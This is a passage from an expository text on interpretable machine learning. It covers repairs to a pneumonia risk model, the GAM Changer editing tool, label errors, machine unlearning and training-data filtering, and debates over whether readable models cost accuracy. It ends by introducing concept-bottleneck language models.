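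Whether the pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want to include it, because asthma patients who get this care are more likely to survive. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide who gets the care.

### Four possible repairs

The hospital could delete the asthma patients from the data and retrain the model. This would remove the effect of their intensive care, but the model would also learn nothing about asthma, so it would give an asthma patient the same risk as an otherwise identical person without asthma. If asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, that risk is too low, and the hospital would need a separate rule for these patients.

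Deleting the asthma column but keeping the patients can be worse, because related features may absorb the effect. In this invented example, wheezing makes no difference to survival but is much more common among asthma patients:

| Patients | Number | Death rate | Prediction without the asthma column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, wheezing | 80 | 5% | 8% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 20 | 5% | 10.9% |
| No asthma, wheezing | 80 | 11% | 8% |
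| No asthma, no wheezing | 820 | 11% | 10.9% |

A model with both the asthma and wheezing features could attribute the whole difference to asthma. Without the asthma column, it can learn only that 8% of wheezing patients die, compared with 10.9% of the others. Most asthma patients still look safer than average, and so do 80 wheezing patients who never had asthma. Nothing in the new model shows that asthma explains this. The real dataset includes both wheezing and chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of features correlated with it.

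The researchers could also have changed the outcomes, recording every asthma patient as a death to reflect how much care they had needed. A model retrained on these records would rate asthma patients as high-risk, but it would predict almost certain death for them and might also raise its predicted risk for other patients who wheeze. Caruana and colleagues concede that this repair treats needing care as if it were the same as dying.

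With an additive model, an editor can change only the asthma term, without changing the data. In the example model in *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), asthma lowers the log odds of death by 0.2. Setting the term to 0 raises an asthma patient's odds of death by 22%, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 12%. The model is not retrained, so the other curves cannot change to reproduce the effect that was removed.

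Choosing a new value for the asthma term is difficult. Zero stands for average risk, but the doctors believed that asthma patients would be at above-average risk without prompt care, and no one can tell from the records how far above. The additive model may also have split the apparent benefit of asthma among several related features during training, in which case changing the asthma term would correct only part of the fault.

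### Editing curves with GAM Changer

Doctors who can spot a bad curve may not be able to write the code to change it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a free program that displays the curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) in a web browser. The user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it with a neighbouring value or set it to zero. The program can also make the selected part rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

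After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for everybody in a sample, the people the edit affects, or a chosen group such as women. It also shows which other features are unusually common among the people affected. For example, the pneumonia model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because it had so few to learn from. The team raised that end of the curve to match slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000 and produced two more false alarms, lowering overall accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that a disproportionate number of the 28 were women.

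The program saves each edit with the time and a note, which the user can expand to explain the reason for the edit. Users can undo edits or return to an earlier version, and must confirm every edit before saving the model.

A physician on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was trained on the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital, using seven measurements and 83 keywords from descriptions of why each child had come in. Because it predicted treatment, it had learned from doctors' decisions as well as from the children's condition. Its AUC was 0.865 before editing.

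The temperature curve was broadly sensible, with higher risk for children who were unusually hot or cold. But the risk peaked at around 96°F (35.6°C), and the physician knew of no reason why that should be more dangerous than 95°F. The team replaced the peak with a straight line. They also levelled a dip between 103 and 104°F, which may have appeared because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. They removed several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F by making the risk rise steadily. The physician feared that a child might otherwise die because their temperature fell in one of the dips.

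The team also had to choose a suitable tool for the breathing-rate curve, which had small fluctuations above the normal range. A straight line would have removed them, but it would also have erased a flat stretch that the physician thought was meaningful, because many children who breathe somewhat fast have asthma or bronchiolitis rather than sepsis. The team instead used the steady-rise tool, which kept most of the flat stretch.

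Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor it there. They had not yet measured whether the edits helped any children.

Seven data scientists tested the program in sessions of about an hour each, using a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the top score for being enjoyable, and its average score for ease of use was 6.14 out of 7. But they were volunteers recruited through the website of Microsoft's *InterpretML* package, and all already built additive models at work. The ratings show that such people like the program, but don't measure whether they make good edits with it.

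Their disagreements may be more informative. The model scored applicants with almost no debt as less likely to repay than those with slightly more. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought people should not be penalised for having no debt. Another would not change the curve without asking a finance expert. Some participants who worked in finance said they already removed odd patterns from their models so that they could explain refusals to applicants. That makes explanations easier to accept, but it could also remove real patterns.

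### Mislabelled data

The outcomes in the pneumonia study were right, but many datasets contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten popular datasets used to test models. They had a model predict each item's label without training on that item, and flagged items where it strongly favored a different label from the one given. The method allows for common confusions, since people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample.

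The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The figure was about 6% for ImageNet, a widely used set of photographs, and 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. However, the workers found errors in only 51% of the flagged labels, so changing all of them automatically would have made many correct labels wrong. Of the 2,916 faulty ImageNet labels, a majority of workers agreed with the model's suggested replacement for only 1,428. Other images showed both the originally labelled object and the suggested one, or neither.

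Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on these datasets. On the mislabelled items, though, larger models tended to reproduce the original errors, while smaller ones were more often right. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if slightly more of the photographs were mislabelled, a smaller network would overtake a larger one on the corrected ImageNet labels. A company with messy data could therefore choose the wrong model because its test data contains the same mistakes as its training data.

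Later methods flag errors more precisely. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) adapts a technique from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and each question's difficulty. Of the questions it flagged in language-model tests, 81% were mislabelled or had subjective answers, compared with 3% of the rest. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI systems, the average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

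Using a language model to relabel data is cheap, but its errors can distort the results. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a language model reading their notes labels all 100 correctly but also labels 5% of the healthy patients as ill. That adds 45 false cases. A perfect diagnostic test would detect only 100 of the 145 labelled cases, so it would appear to miss 31% of them. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found in simulations that when a disease was uncommon, labelling errors distorted the measured share of ill patients detected much more than the measured share of healthy patients correctly cleared.

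### Removing records

Sometimes an accurate record must be removed, for instance because the person it describes has a legal right to have it erased. The surest method is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch, which is quick for a score card but very expensive for a large neural network.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to reduce the retraining needed to delete someone's data. The method divides the data into parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. When somebody asks for a deletion, only the model trained on the shard containing their data needs retraining. The method also adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model before each stage, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the deleted record was added.

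With 20 shards and 50 stages, this method was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet it was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that sharding works for any kind of model, including decision trees. But 20 shards would mean 20 trees that vote, which are much harder to follow than one, so the owner of a readable tree would usually do better to retrain it.

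Even retraining a model from scratch without a particular record does not remove what it can learn from similar records, so deleting one asthma patient's record would leave the asthma pattern in place. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about what those examples represent. Untraining is enough for a person who wants their record erased, but it may do little for a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model.

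Developers often try to remove knowledge from a language model by adjusting the trained model instead of retraining it from scratch. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested three such methods on two models. On Qwen3-8B, one method cut a measure of direct recall from 0.31 to 0.11, but the model still scored 65% on questions about associated knowledge, down from 100%. On a Llama model, the score for associated knowledge fell further, to 35–40%. But the score on a general sanity check also fell, from 100% to 37–52%, so the methods had damaged much more than the knowledge they targeted.

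A low score on questions about the forgotten topic can also be misleading. *Position* (2026) points out that a model retrained without certain data might still answer some questions about it correctly from what it learned elsewhere. A model that refuses every question scores zero but may still have the knowledge.

### Filtering what a language model learns from

Developers can avoid this problem by removing unwanted text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for text related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance*. A program searched each document for technical terms from a list. If a document contained two or more, the program sent it to a small classifier, which judged whether the content was a concern. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. Filtering used less than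 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. These models also withstood more than ten times as much further training aimed at restoring the knowledge as models with safeguards added afterwards did.

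Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information in the prompt. It also seems to work less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specialised facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. They also tried adding documents with false biological information to confuse the model further, but this often raised its score on the test of hazardous knowledge.

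Removing whole documents discards harmless text too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant words and phrases, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than normal in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Restoring its medical ability took 13 times as much further training as restoring that of a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

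*DETER* (2026) reports that relatively little further training can undo the effect of filtering an unwanted subject out of the training data. It proposes adding training steps that push the model away from that subject.

Outsiders usually cannot judge how well a company has filtered its data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from a language model's training text. Several leading developers also say they filter out harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results.

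### Mistakes and bias in the corrections

People who correct a model can also introduce errors. One data scientist who tried GAM Changer worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards cannot prevent users from adding bias or deliberately manipulating predictions.

Accuracy figures are a weak check on whether an edit to a model is right. An edit to part of one curve, wise or harmful, affects few people and barely changes overall accuracy. Accuracy for the people affected is more sensitive, but it is measured against the same records that caused the problem. Raising the risk for asthma patients makes the pneumonia model less accurate on past patients, because those patients did survive. A lender who edited a curve out of prejudice might see a similar drop. The figures show who is affected and by how much,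 but somebody with knowledge from outside the data has to decide whether the change is right.

Some edits also depend on value judgments. The physician on the sepsis project assigned a high risk to very low blood-pressure readings that were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they might do the opposite in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

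Someone who retrains a model until it learns the expected patterns still has to decide which patterns to expect and when to stop, although one participant thought this more objective than editing the model by hand. The final model also contains no record of the rejected versions. With an edited additive model, a reviewer can compare the old and new curves and read the reason for each change, if the owner keeps the edit history and shares it.

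The hospital needs that history too. If an edited pneumonia model leads doctors to admit asthma patients, most of those patients will get good care and survive. The new records will again make asthma look protective, so anyone who retrains the model on them without knowing about the edit will bring the fault back.

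## Does a glass-box model give up accuracy?

A hospital that raises the predicted risk for asthma patients accepts, with good reason, lower accuracy on its past records. Advocates claim that making a model readable in the first place sacrifices little or no accuracy. Many people in machine learning have long believed the opposite.

To test either view, researchers have to compare the best readable model for a task with the best model of any kind. The cost of readability is the difference between their errors on cases that neither model saw in training:

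cost = lowest test error of any readable model − lowest test error of any model

In principle, the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model of any kind, because readable models are a subset of all models. In practice, researchers know only the models that somebody has found, so a well-built score card sometimes beats a carelessly built neural network. The loss in accuracy also depends on what counts as readable. A developer who allows only five-line rule lists will usually lose more accuracy than one who also allows additive models with dozens of curves.

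### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of the trade-off in a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics. One culture assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced the data, while the other used whatever algorithm predicted best. Breiman favored the second approach but thought that the most accurate predictors are not simple, a problem he called the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His own invention, the random forest, predicted better by combining many trees into a model that nobody could read.

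Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman judged simple models by weak examples. He seems to have been thinking of linear models and the trees built by CART, his 1984 program. In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, but the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can follow that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper. CART builds its trees greedily, and Rudin cannot imagine what else anyone could have done on a computer of that period. But a small, accurate tree may exist even when CART fails to find one.

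Rudin's reply works better for linear models than for trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared CART-style trees with GOSDT's provably optimal trees on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The GOSDT trees were much smaller, and so easier to read, but slightly less accurate.

DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme later included a chart of the trade-off, which plotted the accuracy of several kinds of model against their explainability. Rudin pointed out in 2018 that the chart was not based on any data and that its axes had no units. She also doubted that anyone would think it fair to compare CART with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

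### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's theory starts from another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman used it to criticize statisticians who inferred causes from a fitted formula, since two statisticians could fit the same data equally well and reach different conclusions. Rudin and her colleagues use it to argue that an accurate simple model often exists.

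The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within some small tolerance of the best one's. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records end up differently. Suppose the data cover 100 released prisoners of each age, and the true chance of re-arrest is 30% at every age. By luck alone, about a third of the ages will show a rate of 25% or lower, or 35% or higher.
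2. A model flexible enough to follow these accidental ups and downs does worse on new people. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model.
3. Noise also makes models hard to tell apart. One that puts the risk for 23-year-olds at 30% and one that puts it at 32% will have almost the same error. A larger share of the remaining models therefore falls within the tolerance.
4. When the Rashomon set is large, it tends to contain whole neighbourhoods of similar models. The neighbourhood of a wiggly curve usually includes a smoother one.
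5. Some of the accurate models are therefore simple.

For the fourth step, suppose that every complex function has a simple function within a distance δ (delta) of it. If the Rashomon set contains everything within δ of some complex function, it also contains that function's simple neighbour. If four such neighbourhoods fit inside the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple functions.

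So a large Rashomon set and a steep trade-off should rarely occur together. The best simple model may still be less accurate than the best complex one, by as much as the tolerance. Whether that gap matters depends on how many cases the model will be used to decide and how serious each mistake would be.

The argument also requires that outcomes be noisy enough and that simple models be able to approximate complex ones. Recognising objects in photographs fails the noise condition. Whether a given photograph contains a chair doesn't vary, so a good enough model can be right nearly every time, and one that is right 90% of the time falls far outside the tolerance. Rudin accepts that deep networks have major advantages in this kind of task.

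She puts language in the same category, which is less convincing. Predicting the next word in a sentence is noisy by her definition, because the earlier words do not determine it. But enormous neural networks predict it far better than any short formula does. Language seems to fail the other condition, because no short formula comes close to what those networks compute.

### Hoadley's scorecard

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, had described much the same pattern in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 features all performed equally well on test data. He then tried making small adjustments to the company's scorecard for different groups of customers, but none improved it. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had earlier built from the same data.

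Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm. Hoadley's experience can't settle the disagreement, because he was describing his own employer's product and a network with 2,000 weights is tiny by today's standards.

The statistician David Hand studied a large public collection of datasets and found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). The remaining gap may still matter. If predictive power means improvement over guessing, and the best model has an AUC of 0.90, a model with 90% of its power has an AUC of 0.86.

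### Recent head-to-head tests

The health-survey study that exposed the leaked diagnoses also compared the EBM directly with opaque models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained each of their ten models five times, on different random splits of the data. With the two suspect features removed, six of the models had these average AUCs:

| Model | Kind | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Glass-box | 0.8405 |
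| EBM | Glass-box | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| TabPFN v2 | Pretrained neural network | 0.8395 |
| TabICL | Pretrained neural network | 0.8440 |

CatBoost's lead of 0.0009 over the EBM means that it correctly ranked about one more pair in every 1,000, where each pair is one person who had had a heart attack and one who had not. Before the test, the researchers decided to treat a difference of up to 0.005, or five pairs in 1,000, as unimportant. Statistical tests ruled out the EBM trailing any of its nine rivals by more than that. The researchers then applied the models, without retraining and with three fewer features, to 430,755 people from the following year's survey, and the EBM was 0.0016 behind the best model.

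The EBM was also faster to use, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

But plain logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best model. Complexity hardly helped on this task, as we would expect from the Rashomon argument when the outcome is so noisy. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether an EBM can perform as well as opaque models when complexity does help.

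A better test of that is predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* reproduces AUCs for this and two other tasks from the documentation of Microsoft's *InterpretML* package:

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
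| Credit-card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

On the income data, XGBoost beat logistic regression by 0.020, and the EBM achieved all of that gain with curves that people can inspect. The heart-disease result is much less certain. When the paper's researchers retrained the EBM, its AUC was 0.887, below the documented figure for logistic regression. The tie on fraud is real but not very useful to advocates of readability, because the dataset's owners had anonymized the features.

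These figures come from the EBM's own makers, who chose the comparison. Independent results in credit scoring are similar. Schwartz and colleagues report that their glass-box models, with only ten features, performed comparably to XGBoost on loans from the American company Lending Club. They also cite an estimate that machine learning could cut banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%. With so much money at stake, a bank will care about small gains in accuracy and should check whether an EBM would also provide them.

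Larger comparisons support the additive models in particular. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, though that study concentrated on additive models and used fewer datasets. The newer paper tested 16 combinations of readable method and task on 216 datasets. It included no opaque models, so it cannot show whether readable models are less accurate, but it shows how much the choice of readable model matters. In predicting quantities, such as prices, the EBM did best. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, was a close second, and linear models did worst. On yes-or-no questions, the EBM had a slight advantage and most of the other methods performed similarly.

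An organisation that tries only logistic regression could therefore conclude that readability is expensive when it has simply chosen the wrong readable model.

### Where opaque models win

Rudin wrote in 2025 that enormously complex neural networks had not made progress on a great many noisy problems because they could not. Results since then make that claim hard to defend for tabular data.

The change comes from tabular foundation models, such as the early examples TabICL and TabPFN. Developers train such a model once, often on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of new cases without retraining. The model is opaque because it computes each prediction from the whole table at once, using tens of millions of learned numbers.

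Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public ranking of methods for tabular data. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tasks that did not reflect a real use. In 2025 the foundation models were already the strongest on small datasets, while boosted trees were still highly competitive overall. By October 2026 the foundation models were well ahead.

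The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 entries. The leader, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, is rated 1,957. LightGBM, a leading program for boosted trees, reaches 1,411 even after careful tuning and averaging over several versions. Kumo-Tabular should therefore beat it on about 96% of datasets.

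Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets. In some of these, the test cases come from a later period than the training cases or from different groups, as they often do in real use. The boosted trees and linear models below had the same tuning and averaging as LightGBM had in *TabArena*:

| Model | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,429 | 7.8% |
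| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,377 | 11.0% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,150 | 17.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,113 | 19.0% |
| Linear models | 908 | 29.0% |

Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on 83% of these datasets and the linear models on 95%.

A rating reflects how often a model wins, not by how much, so TabICL's lead of 0.001 over the EBM in the health survey would count as a win like any other. The last column of the table shows the size of the gap as improvability, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than a given model's, averaged over all the datasets. If a model has an AUC of 0.85 and its error is the remaining 0.15, cutting that error by 17% would raise the AUC to about 0.875, a gain many times larger than the gap between the EBM and its rivals in the health survey.

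Improvability can exaggerate differences too. If one model has an AUC of 0.998 and another 0.999, the second has half the error of the first, although both are nearly perfect. A hospital can't tell from an average over many datasets whether the gap on its own patients would be this small or large enough to matter.

The BeyondArena results also leave out the most relevant competitor, the EBM. Linear models are the only glass-box models among the 41 entries, and Rudin considers them too simple for most tasks. So the 29% is the loss from using a linear model, not from using the best readable model. Still, the EBM is usually said to match boosted trees, and if it only did that on these datasets, it would be clearly behind the best foundation models.

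The health-survey study can't settle the question because its foundation models are out of date. Even a newer version of TabICL ranks only 16th on each of the two collections. Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that later models may behave differently. Repeating their comparison with the current leaders would show whether the EBM still keeps up.

### The missing measure of readability

Rudin's complaint that DARPA's chart had no units also applies to the claim that there is no trade-off. Accuracy has several well-defined measures, but there is no agreed way to measure how readable a model is. An advocate can therefore use a more complicated model to avoid losing accuracy and still call it readable.

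*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* measures readability only within a family of models, by counting the terms in a linear model or the nodes in a tree. Linear models showed a clear trade-off. Adding squared features and products of features often improved accuracy but sharply increased the number of terms. The researchers could not say whether a tree with 20 nodes is easier to read than an EBM with 20 curves. Kruschel and colleagues tried to rate different families on one scale, but their criteria ranked decision trees low, which most people would find odd.

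*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who deny the trade-off say it is seldom seen in practice, and that they attribute this largely to the lack of an objective measure of interpretability. That is a weak basis for denying the trade-off, which may exist even if nobody can measure it.

Their own study uses a narrower measure, how well people understand each feature. Volunteers rated the features in two datasets, one about phone customers who might change provider and the other about physical signs of smoking. The researchers picked the ten most useful features in each dataset, built models on the five that people understood best, and compared them with models built on the five most useful. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they have not yet tested whether users find the resulting explanations clearer. A model can be impossible to follow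 even if every feature in it is familiar.

### Can simplicity cost both accuracy and fairness?

In 2019, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan raised a more fundamental objection to simple models that rank people for something scarce, such as college places or loans. They called a model simple if it treats people who differ in relevant ways as if they were the same, as a short decision tree or a model that ignores some of the features does. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, for any such model there is a more detailed one that both picks better candidates and gives more places to the disadvantaged group.

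An invented example shows how this can happen. A bank can make 100 loans and has 200 applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Would repay | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners with a good payment record | 50 | 95% | 20% |
| Homeowners with a poor payment record | 50 | 60% | 20% |
| Renters with a good payment record | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| Renters with a poor payment record | 50 | 50% | 60% |

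Suppose the bank's model uses only whether people own their homes. 77.5% of homeowners and 70% of renters would repay, so the bank lends to all the homeowners. It can expect 77.5% of the loans to be repaid, and 20 of the loans go to the disadvantaged group. If the model also used payment records, the bank would lend to everyone with a good record. It could then expect 92.5% of the loans to be repaid, and 40 would go to the disadvantaged group. The simpler model hurts reliable renters by grouping them with unreliable ones.

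Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that simplifying a model creates an incentive to use group membership against people. When a model ignores a relevant feature, membership in the disadvantaged group can serve as a crude substitute for it. A lender could then make the model more accurate by lowering the score of everyone in that group. It would have no reason to do this if it had the full information.

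The theorem is a serious objection to very short rule lists and score cards, but a weaker one to glass-box models in general. The better model in the example is readable and has only two features. An additive model that uses every feature will usually give different scores to people with different records, so it is not "simple" in the theorem's sense.

The theorem also assumes that the true risks are known. In practice, analysts have to estimate them from limited, noisy data, so a more detailed model may do worse on new people, for the reasons given in the Rashomon argument. The proof shows that a better model exists, but not that anyone could find it or how much better it would be.

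### The price of building one

Glass-box models can take much longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, GOSDT took about 100 times as long as an ordinary decision-tree program. More flexible readable methods, including the EBM, needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as the simplest ones.

The delay is often small in absolute terms. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, an EBM with standard settings took four minutes to train on the income data and nearly eight on the fraud data. Better settings cut the training time on the income data to 26 seconds with no loss of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues spent roughly 2,700 to 3,500 hours of graphics-processor time training their foundation model. Users of such a model skip the training but need more computation every time they make predictions. An EBM would probably be cheaper for a health service that scores millions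 of people.

Expert time is harder to reduce. Someone has to define meaningful features, look through the curves and ask a doctor or engineer about the strange ones. Rudin complained in 2018 that researchers learned deep learning but not interpretable methods, and that the standard software did little to help. *InterpretML* appeared the following year and made EBMs much easier to build, but experts still have to review them.

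*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* suggests that analysts start with a linear model or a small tree, move on to an additive model, and only then try something opaque, measuring how much accuracy they gain at each step. An organisation that does this learns how much accuracy it would give up on its own data by using a readable model, which it can't learn from a general ranking. It will underestimate the loss if its opaque model is poor, and overestimate it if its readable model is poor.

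### Do readable models help people fix the data?

Rudin's boldest reply is that readability can increase accuracy. Comparisons like those above use the same fixed dataset for every method, but in real projects analysts check the results, fix the problems they notice in the data and train again. If a readable model helps them notice more problems, they may end up with better predictions than they would with an opaque model.

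Rudin's main example is a project that began in 2007 to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included notes typed by dispatchers and records of electrical cables going back to the 1880s. On any fixed version of the data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%, and complex ones did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments led the team to correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions about how the records were produced. She reports that this improved the predictions significantly, and that in the end the most accurate models were short and used meaningful features.

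Hoadley's scorecard may be another case. Rudin suggests that it beat the neural network because its designers could find and fix its faults more easily, but this explanation is a guess. The pneumonia model's flat curve for heart rate likewise showed how the people who compiled the data had recorded normal values, although nobody reported that knowing this made the model more accurate.

The health survey supports part of the argument, because decisions about the data affected accuracy far more than the choice of model. The AUCs of all ten models were within 0.0045 of one another, while removing the two suspect features changed every AUC by about 0.05. Adding artificial heart-attack cases to balance the data, another common step, cut the AUC from 0.843 to 0.809. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose which features to remove before training any model, based on knowledge of medicine and the survey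 rather than an EBM's curves.

Opaque models can also help people improve their data. Schwartz and colleagues used one to choose their ten features. An organisation could also use a readable model to find faults in a dataset, repair them, and then train an opaque model on the repaired data and deploy it. This would apparently have gained nothing in New York, but it might gain something with one of the new foundation models.

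The claim that readable models lead to better data rests mainly on case reports, written by people who already favoured readable models. Teams that studied their models' curves and found nothing useful had less reason to publish. In a fairer test, researchers would give many teams the same messy records, randomly assign each team a readable or an opaque model, and let the teams repair the data as they saw fit. The researchers would then compare the teams' final predictions on new cases they had checked by hand.

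## Can a language model be built as a glass box?

Most of the glass-box models described so far start from a table of named features. A language model turns text into long lists of unnamed numbers, so it has no named features to list on a score card. Researchers have tried three ways of building networks that are easier to read. The start-up Guide Labs passes a language model's output through thousands of named concepts. Researchers at OpenAI remove nearly all the connections inside a network. A third group derives each layer of a network from a stated mathematical goal.

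### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first predicts properties that people have named, called concepts, and then uses only those to predict the final answer. Given a knee X-ray, for example, it might estimate whether there are bone spurs and whether the joint space has narrowed, and use those estimates to predict how severe the arthritis is. A doctor who thinks the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can change that value and see the new prediction.

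Training requires two labels for each case, one for the concepts and one for the final answer, and it minimises two losses together:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

The prediction loss is high when the final answer is wrong, and the concept loss is high when the concepts do not match their labels. The number λ sets how much the concept loss counts. In the original design, the second step is a weighted sum, which is easy to follow. The first step can be an ordinary, opaque neural network.

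### Leakage

A concept's value can carry information that its name does not suggest, a fault called leakage. Suppose that every patient in a group has a bone spur, and that the older ones have worse arthritis. The network could give "bone spur" a value of 0.97 for older patients and 0.91 for younger ones. If the concept loss is the negative logarithm of the value, it is 0.03 for the first group and 0.09 for the second, so the difference adds little to the loss. The second step can use that difference to predict worse arthritis for older patients. A doctor would read both values as meaning that the patient has a bone spur, but if the doctor corrected 0.91 to 1, the model would treat the patient as older.

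Koh and colleagues could prevent this by training the two steps separately and giving the second step the true labels, which contain no hidden signal. But the second step is then not trained on the imperfect predictions it will receive in use.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Doctors can label a few thousand X-rays, but nobody had labelled the concepts in enough text to train a language model. In the technical report on its model Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company describes how it automated the work:

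1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, typically of about 150 tokens. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk tags for its topic, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. Mistral named the remaining clusters, and further rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. About 33,000 concepts were left, such as "Fire behavior and resistance" and "Careers in sales and support".
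3. The company trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text, and ran it on about 11 billion chunks, well over a trillion tokens.

The labels are rough. They show that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, but not where. Guide Labs had Mistral, a language model, rate their relevance from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present. The concepts from the second step averaged 3.50, but those that the smaller model assigned to new text, which Steerling learned from, averaged only 2.94. Mistral had itself written the tags and named the concepts it was judging, although human raters gave scores about 0.4 higher on small samples.

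### Adding up one token's score

At each position in a text, Steerling's main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state. An ordinary language model uses this list to score every token in its vocabulary. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

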